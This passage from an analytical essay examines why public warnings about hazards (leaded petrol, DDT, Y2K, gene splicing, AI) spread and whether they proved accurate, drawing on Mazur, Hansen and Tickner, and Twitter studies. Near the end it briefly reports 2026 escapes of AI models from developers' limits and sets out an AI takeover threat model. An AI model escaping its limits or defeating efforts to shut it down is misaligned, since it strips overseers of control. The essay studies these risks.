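Newspapers seem to have been drawn to the executives who signed the sentence on AI extinction because their support was surprising, and surprise may also explain part of the gap in how far the AI posts spread. Leike and Sharma had led safety teams, and readers expect safety researchers to worry, whereas Coxon had trained the models. But Shumer's success shows that a warning can spread even when the writer isn't speaking against their own interest. All of these experiments also measured whether people changed their minds, and someone can believe a warning without sharing it, or share it to mock it.

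### Moment: recent events and competition for attention

An argument that gets little attention in one decade can spread widely in the next. Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher at the US National Cancer Institute, believed that traces of industrial chemicals were a major cause of cancer. He testified to Congress in 1952 and 1957, at hearings on chemicals in food. Mazur says the strict law on food additives that Congress passed in 1958 got little notice. Carson relied heavily on Hueper, sent him parts of her manuscript, and made a version of his argument in her 1962 bestseller.

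Both the author and the moment had changed by then. Carson was already famous for her books about the sea, and her agent and editor were friends who arranged for *The New Yorker* to print long extracts. The magazine's readers knew little about pesticides, but they had followed the fallout debate for years, and she compared the two dangers explicitly. Mazur also gives some credit to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in Europe, but by his own dates it cannot have caused the first burst of interest. The extracts began on June 16 and the *New York Times* praised them on July 2, while thalidomide became a national sensation only on July 15. News about the drug could still have helped the book in September.

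Climate scientists' warnings about global warming likewise attracted little public attention until the summer of 1988, when the United States had extreme heat and drought.

An event helps a warning spread only if people see it as proof of that warning. From 1917 to 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium, shaping their brushes with their tongues, and by 1931 eighteen of them had died. The doctor Harrison Martland warned that ten millionths of a gram of radium in the skeleton could kill. Dial painters changed their methods, but few people drew the broader lesson that tiny doses of radiation could be dangerous, and doctors used X-rays more and more, even for acne. Sharma and Shumer had access to the same news in the same week, but only Shumer based his warning on the new abilities of AI tools.

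Anthony Downs, an economist, offered a general account of timing in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 article that the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. He thought that public interest in most American domestic problems follows five stages:

1. The problem exists and worries some experts, but the public ignores it.
2. A dramatic event, or something else, alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve the problem quickly.
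3. People realize that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and a newer problem takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals.

Downs expected public attention to go through a cycle of rise and decline when three conditions held: a minority suffers from the problem, a majority or a powerful group benefits from its cause, and the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. Leaded petrol met all three in 1925. Its known victims were a few dozen workers, millions of people drove, and the deaths had stopped. Interest collapsed after the conference in Washington, as Downs would have expected. But he also wrote that a problem that has been through the cycle almost always gets more attention afterward than it did before anyone discovered it.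 That did not happen with leaded petrol, which the public forgot for decades.

Y2K fits Downs's cycle badly. The danger threatened nearly everyone, awareness kept rising while concern fell, and interest ended because the date passed. Recombinant DNA fits it partly. Newsmagazine coverage stopped abruptly after 1977, but one reason was evidence that the hazard was small, which Downs does not list among his reasons for declining interest.

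Downs's idea that public attention creates institutions that outlast it has better support. Hogwood (1985) found that the creation and reorganization of US government bodies usually peaked while public concern was highest or immediately afterward. Cambridge, for example, passed its ordinance on recombinant DNA within a year of the first hearing. Downs's account is less useful for predicting which warning will spread next, because its second stage can begin with a dramatic event "or for other reasons", which could include any cause.

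*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource for which many problems compete in "arenas" such as the news media. Every arena has a limited carrying capacity, such as the number of pages in a newspaper. To keep its place, a problem needs a steady supply of fresh drama. Success in one arena can bring success in others, as when Coxon's thread led to television interviews and then to statements from senators.

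Geels and Penna (2015), in a summary of this work quoted by the blog post *Celebrity status*, describe three levels of public attention. A few problems attain "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most remain on the margins. Concern about nanoparticles stayed at the middle level through the 2000s, while Wiener's warning about control had no group to keep it there.

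Warnings compete for attention, so how far one spreads depends partly on the others. Suppose newspapers have front-page room for three warnings a month and thirty authors want the space. If all thirty write more vividly, only three will still make the front page. A feature that helps one author can therefore be useless once everyone has it, which may be one more reason the statement against Anthropic started slowly, after several years of dramatic letters.

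Social media lets anyone post, and posts on X have no page limit, but the limit on attention remains because readers have no more time than before. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, a 2008 paper on blogs, found that they expanded carrying capacity and gave outsiders more of a voice. But only a few blogs became important, and bloggers still had to compete for coverage in the established media.

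Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is a good test of how much the moment can help a warning spread. Hinton was far more eminent than Coxon and gave up his job so that he could speak freely about similar dangers. Lichtenberg argues that in 2023 people were mostly astonished by AI, so the warning had to succeed on its merits, whereas by September 2026 voters were already angry. He cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% were worried about higher electricity prices from data centers. This is plausible, but AI was already getting attention in 2023. Hinton left five months after ChatGPT appeared and within weeks of the pause letter. He also told his story to a newspaper, so there is no view count to compare with Coxon's.

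### Chance and early sharing

In the experiments with unknown songs, much of a song's success depended on early chance events. If warnings spread the same way, many of the explanations above could be attempts to find reasons for results that came from chance.

For the AI warnings, chance is a serious rival. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or joint statement over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. Suppose that all five were equally good and that each had a 20% chance of becoming a sensation. The chance that at least one would succeed is then

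1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A sensation was likely even if nothing set the winner apart, and afterward people would certainly have found something that did.

They would not have had to look hard. Take the four resignation letters and essays that appeared on X, of which two spread widely. A yes-or-no feature assigned by coin toss has a 1 in 16 chance of being present in exactly those two. With nine such features to choose from, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

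1 − (15/16)⁹ ≈ 44%.

Chance explains less where institutions passed the warning on, as auditors and suppliers did with Y2K. Planning can also make authors less dependent on early luck. Carson published first in *The New Yorker*, the biologists of 1974 held a press conference, and Coxon spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Planning doesn't always work, and it didn't for the organizers of the statement against Anthropic.

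Countries are the closest historical equivalent to the separate copies of the song market. Alarm about Y2K was much greater in New Zealand than in Italy, though the bug was the same. Hooker (2010) reports in *Health Scares* that fears about power lines and mobile phone masts led to very different rules in Australia, Italy and Britain. Chance would produce such differences, but she traces them to factors such as alliances between activists and politicians and the regulations already in place. Because each country's history happened only once, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to luck.

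### What sixteen cases can settle

A single counterexample is enough to refute a strong claim, such as that a warning spreads only if its author makes a sacrifice, or only if it proposes a remedy. Every widely spread warning in the table followed some recent event, but events are so common that a reader who looked for one could probably find it for the warnings that didn't spread too.

Sixteen cases cannot show how much each feature helps a warning spread. Nine features that are either present or absent can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways, so at least 496 combinations have no example. The features also tend to occur together. Famous authors get better launches and may wait for a good moment, which makes it hard to separate the effects of author, launch and moment. The cases are not independent either, since Carson borrowed from the fallout debate and the organizers of AI letters had seen earlier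 letters succeed.

Hooker reviewed a larger collection, 158 publications covering 49 health scares from mad cow disease to breast implants, but still could not identify a simple cause. Public ignorance, sensational reporting and government inaction sometimes contributed, but none was the main explanation. News coverage depended most on whether journalists had events to report, people to quote and a story that already had momentum. Her collection, too, leaves out scares that never started.

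Researchers could do better by collecting warnings before anyone knows which ones will spread. They might take every open letter and public resignation over AI in a given year, remove the names and view counts, and ask people who had not seen them to rate how vivid and simple each one was. Comparing those ratings with each warning's later reach would remove most of the hindsight bias. To estimate the author's effect, they could show the same text under different names and record who passes it on.

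## Were the warnings that spread the accurate ones?

Vivid wording, a famous author and a well-timed event can help a false warning spread as easily as a true one. To find out whether widely publicized warnings are more or less accurate than others, someone has to check old warnings against what scientists have since established.

### Mazur's 31 health warnings

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur, the sociologist who tried to explain the success of *Silent Spring*, judged whether the hazards behind 31 American health scares were real. The scares dated from 1948 to 1971 and came from Edward Lawless's collection of public alarms. Mazur had 30 to 50 years of later research to go on. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a Resources for the Future notice of a talk he gave, mentions cases such as birth control pills, mercury pollution, X-rays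 and radioactive waste.

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources from the institute that published the book, gives the book's count as 18 true warnings and 13 false ones. A warning's source was the best clue to whether it was true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared when the news was not full of other health threats. Warnings that sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to promote were "no more or less likely to be valid" than the rest.

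An example shows how much each clue should change a reader's mind. Suppose that 15 of the 31 warnings came from ordinary research and that 12 of those were true, against 6 of the other 16. These numbers are invented, but they fit Mazur's totals. Research would then have produced 12 of the 18 true warnings and only 3 of the 13 false ones, so learning that a warning came from research should multiply the odds that it is true by

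(12/18) / (3/13) ≈ 2.9.

Someone who gives a new warning a 20% chance of being true puts the odds at 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 2.9 gives about 0.72, which is a probability of 0.72 / 1.72, or 42%. The table shows the same calculation for the other clues, with a made-up ratio of 1.5 for a warning that appears alone.

| What the reader learns | Odds multiplied by | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
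| It came from ordinary research | 2.9 | 42% |
| It came from officials or campaigners | 0.43 | 10% |
| No other health scares are in the news | 1.5 | 27% |
| It is getting heavy publicity | 1 | 20% |

Mazur's finding on publicity is less firm than it sounds, because 31 cases are few. If about half of the warnings had been heavily promoted, the true and false groups could easily differ by chance by as much as

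1.96 × √(0.25/18 + 0.25/13) ≈ 0.36,

or 36 percentage points. He could therefore have missed a fairly strong link between publicity and truth in either direction.

Lawless collected only warnings that had become public controversies. Among these 31, Mazur could compare warnings that received more coverage with those that received less, but not with warnings that never reached the press. His result leaves open whether journalists are good at choosing which warnings to report.

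Rachel Carson would have done badly on both of Mazur's useful clues. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, not as a research scientist, and her readers already remembered other scares, over thalidomide and, in 1959, over cranberries treated with a weedkiller. Mazur counts the cranberry scare as a false alarm. Yet Carson's warning about DDT is one of the most important in the history of environmental politics. Resources notes that odds are a poor guide to a particular case.

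### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Other writers have collected scares they consider groundless. The American Council on Science and Health's *Five Decades of Health Panics Surveyed by Science Group* (2004) concluded that panics over food and the environment are almost never based on good scientific evidence. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested such claims. It checked 88 cases of allegedly needless regulation, many of them from a book the Council had published, against the findings of expert panels and scientific reviews.

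They accepted only four. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: regulators had taken mandatory action against a suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner list their verdicts on all 88 cases in a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, and they add up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
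|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Harmful in some other way | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Saccharin |

The definition suits a study of regulators, but it leaves out one of the best-known false alarms of recent decades. In 1998 a study of 12 children published in *The Lancet* suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the 1998 study's authors withdrew their support in 2004. By then many British parents had refused the vaccine. The scare doesn't count as one of the four because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine.

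For the question of whether famous warnings are true, it makes no difference whether a regulator acted. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the cases with a clear verdict would divide into 28 true and 15 false, and

28 / (28 + 15) ≈ 65%

would be true, not far from Mazur's 18 out of 31, or 58%. That is a high share for cases that critics had picked out as examples of needless alarm. But it depends on whether the 28 "real risks" were real.

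In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that many of the warnings that spread were not accurate. He complained that Hansen and colleagues had called highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In his view, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proof of causation. For dioxin, they had relied on assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow. He wrote that such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

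Hansen and colleagues published a reply in the same issue. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by their main finding and say they made their method transparent so that others could repeat it. Someone who accepts Cox's objection would move some cases from "real" to "undecided", but the number of proven false alarms would still be small.

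The number of confirmed false alarms was bound to be small, because proving that something is harmless is much harder than proving that it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for those that probably do not cause cancer. By that standard, most false alarms will remain "undecided" for a long time. Researchers also disagree about individual cases. Hansen and Tickner rate the cranberry scare as undecided, while Mazur considers it false, and they classify the flavoring MSG as a real risk, along with Agent Orange.

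### True and false news on Twitter

Mazur found no link between publicity and truth, but *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that false claims spread more readily than true ones. The study covered about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. Each chain began with a claim that at least one of six fact-checking organizations had investigated. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The difference held in every category, including science. Automated accounts did not explain it, and neither did popularity, since the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average.

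Vosoughi and colleagues suspected novelty was part of the reason. They compared the claims with what users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days and found the false ones less familiar. False claims also drew replies with more surprise and disgust, while true ones drew more sadness, joy and trust. The result for sadness agrees with Berger and Milkman's finding that sadness makes people less likely to share an article.

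Fact-checkers may choose unusual claims, so three students checked a second sample of 13,240 chains that no fact-checking organization had looked at. The results were nearly identical. However, true stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate chains, each started by a different tweet. A single tweet of a false story tends to go further, but a true story may make up for this by having more people post it independently.

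Vosoughi and colleagues had reported that false news traveled through longer and wider chains of shares than true news, which suggested that it spread in a different way. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). They compared true and false chains of equal size and found almost no difference in shape. The false chains were longer and wider mainly because they were bigger, and they were bigger because each person was more likely to pass the story on.

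If each person who shares a true story brings in 0.5 new sharers on average, the average chain will have 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 people in it. If a false story brings in 70% more, or 0.85, the average chain will have 1 / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7. The reanalysis therefore corrects the account of how false news spreads, but false news still reaches more people. According to Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), psychologists have found that asking people to think about accuracy before they share reduces the spread of false news but not of true news. Some people evidently share false stories without asking themselves whether the stories are true.

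These studies apply only partly to technology warnings, because a fact-checker can investigate a claim that a laboratory has leaked a germ but not a claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The studies suggest that false statements made in a warning will spread further than true ones. They cannot show the same about forecasts, because nobody could label the forecasts true or false at the time.

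### Scoring the warnings part by part

The next table scores the sixteen warnings compared earlier on hazard, size, date and remedy. A dash means the warning gave too little information to score.

| Warning | Spread widely | Hazard | Size | Date | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1898 | No | True | – | Already happening | – |
| Leaded petrol, 1924–25 | Yes | True | Too large at first | Slow harm, correctly | Ban, sound |
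| Leaded petrol, 1926 | No | True | About right | Slow harm, correctly | Research, never done |
| Thinking machines, 1960 | No | Unresolved | Unresolved | – | – |
| Pesticides, 1962 | Yes | True for wildlife | Disputed for people | Already happening | Disputed |
| Gene splicing, 1973 | No | False for accidents | – | – | Committee, useful |
| Gene splicing, 1976 | Yes | False for accidents | Much too large | – | Local ban, unnecessary |
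| Y2K, 1971–79 | No | True | – | Correct | Sound |
| Y2K, 1996–99 | Yes | True | Worst forecasts too large | Correct | Sound for vital systems |
| Grey goo, 2000–04 | Yes | Unresolved | Unresolved | Too early | Untried |
| Nanoparticles, 2002–09 | No | True for some materials | Unknown | – | Tests, sound |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Yes | Partly true | Unresolved | – | Untried |
| AI extinction sentence, 2023 | Yes | Unresolved | Unresolved | – | – |
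| Sharma, February 2026 | No | Too vague | – | – | – |
| Shumer, February 2026 | Yes | Partly true | Unresolved | Looks plausible | Untested |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Unresolved | Unresolved | Open until 2030 | Untried |

These verdicts are judgments, and some need defending. "Sound for vital systems" follows the engineers on power stations and John Quiggin on ordinary offices. The gene splicing verdicts rest on the later experiments with mice and laboratory bacteria, and they do not cover deliberate misuse. The remedy for DDT is disputed because critics blame the restrictions for deaths from malaria.

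Among the warnings that spread widely and have a fairly clear verdict, three identified a real hazard (leaded petrol, pesticides and Y2K) and one did not (gene splicing). Among those that did not spread, four were true and one was false. These are too few cases to show whether the two groups differ in accuracy. Historians also tend to remember obscure warnings that came true, which makes the warnings that did not spread look more accurate than they were.

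Leaded petrol, gene splicing and Y2K are more informative, because warnings about each spread at some times and not at others. Lead was as poisonous in 1926, when the newspapers had lost interest, as in 1924, and two-digit years were as faulty in 1971 as in 1998. In all three cases the warnings' reach changed greatly while the facts about the hazard stayed the same, so the warnings' accuracy cannot explain the change.

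The more famous versions of these warnings were less accurate about the size of the danger. The little-noticed committee report of 1926 was more careful about lead than Yandell Henderson's first statements were, and Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll were more careful about gene splicing than Mayor Vellucci. The most prominent predictions about Y2K were of whole societies breaking down. Three pairs are weak evidence, but they fit the chain experiments, in which people who retold a warning dropped its qualifications.

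Predicted dates were accurate when they could be calculated and poor when they depended on someone inventing something. Robert Bemer knew in 1971 exactly when the clocks would fail. But I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Bill Joy thought in 2000 that self-copying machines were quite likely within 20 years, and both were too early. These examples don't show that such forecasts always come too early, because a warning about something 50 years away rarely makes the news and so rarely enters a list like this one.

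A mistaken warning can lead to a sensible remedy. Hansen and Tickner defend the labels that the United States required on saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Nobody could have known then that the mechanism behind the rats' cancer did not matter in people. The same defense applies to the biologists who put off their experiments in 1974.

### How prevention blurs the verdicts

One of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms shows what evidence can overcome the prevention problem. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans. About 40 million of some 200 million had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program over a suspected link to a rare nerve disease. No epidemic came, and the vaccine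 does not explain why, because most Americans had not received it and the virus did not reappear anywhere else in the world that winter either.

Without such a comparison, a quiet outcome proves much less. Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true and nobody acts, there is a 20% chance that disaster will fail to appear anyway. If it is true and people take precautions, the chance is 90%. If it is false, nothing will happen in either case. After a quiet outcome, the probability that the warning was true is

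(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17% if nobody acted, but

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47% if people took precautions.

In the second case the observer has learned almost nothing.

Warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol are easier to check, because governments let the exposure continue for decades and the harm appeared. The lead warning can also be tested in reverse, since children's blood lead fell as leaded petrol disappeared. Restrictions on pesticides followed the warning, so the damage that unlimited spraying would have done can only be estimated.

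Direct tests largely avoid the problem for gene splicing, but less so for Y2K. Setting the clock forward on individual systems could not show how much would have broken at once without repairs, so the score for size covers only the worst forecasts.

The comparison of nanotubes with asbestos is harder to judge. If it led manufacturers to handle nanotubes more carefully, they may have prevented the illnesses that would have confirmed it. Diseases like those caused by asbestos also take decades to appear. The absence of grey goo is poor evidence either way, because nobody has built the machine that would make it.

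### Have the AI warnings come true?

AI warnings usually combine a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about the harm that will follow. People can already check some of the claims about ability. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

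That is a more than sixteenfold increase in thirteen months, and it supports Matt Shumer's warning of February 2026. Because the index covers many projects by many people, it also partly answers the complaint that his evidence was anecdotal. It is weaker evidence for his prediction about jobs. When an agent fails on 59% of projects, someone still has to find out which ones, and a client who hires an agent for one project may still hire people for others. Freelance projects are also a poor guide to work in a law firm or an accounting department, where much of the job is dealing with clients and taking responsibility for mistakes.

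How accurate the pause letter seems has depended on when it was judged. Its organizers argued in March 2023 that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. Two and a half years later, in the first results of the index, the best agent matched professionals on only one project in forty, and a critic could have called the claim a large exaggeration. By November 2026, the best agent matched them on about two in five. The letter's question about automating away all the jobs remains open, but it no longer concerns a distant future.

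The escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 are relevant to the fear of losing control because they confirm that developers do not always keep their systems within the limits they set. Nobody died, and the escapes do not confirm that such systems could defeat a determined effort to shut them down.

Extinction remains unresolved, and progress in ability settles less of it than one might think. For AI to kill everyone, companies would have to build systems far more capable than people, those systems would have to act against human interests, people would have to fail to stop them, and the outcome would have to be extinction and not some smaller disaster. Suppose a reader puts the four chances, each assuming the ones before it, at 50%, 50%, 40% and 50%. The total is

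0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5%.

If a reader raises the first number to 90% because of results like those on the Remote Labor Index, the total becomes 9%. That is a large change in a risk of this kind, but the other three numbers matter just as much, and an index of freelance work provides little evidence about them. Faster progress might also affect those numbers, for example by leaving less time to develop safeguards.

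Mazur's clues would count against Coxon's warning. Coxon announced his fears in a resignation thread rather than a research report, when the news was already full of AI. But Mazur derived those clues from warnings about pills, pesticides and radiation, whose effects scientists could test on animals or trace in the population. No institution can measure the effects of a machine that does not exist yet. Mazur's 58% is no guide to extinction warnings either, because no sample that people survive to study could include a true warning of extinction.

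These warnings will be harder to judge than most. The biologists at Fort Detrick could reassure people about gene splicing for years because the bacteria they tested stayed much the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a model's good behavior in a test is only limited evidence of how its successor will behave. And if the companies do slow down, as Coxon and Dario Amodei both asked, and 2030 passes without a disaster, people won't be able to tell from that alone whether the slowdown prevented one or there was nothing to fear.

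Amodei's own warning can be judged sooner, because the period he gave for a possible takeover of the internet by AI agents ends between March and September 2027. If companies carry on as before and no takeover happens, his warning will look too early, though he said only that a takeover was possible. If they add the safeguards he asked for and no takeover happens, judging his warning will require finding out whether agents without those safeguards could have taken over the internet.
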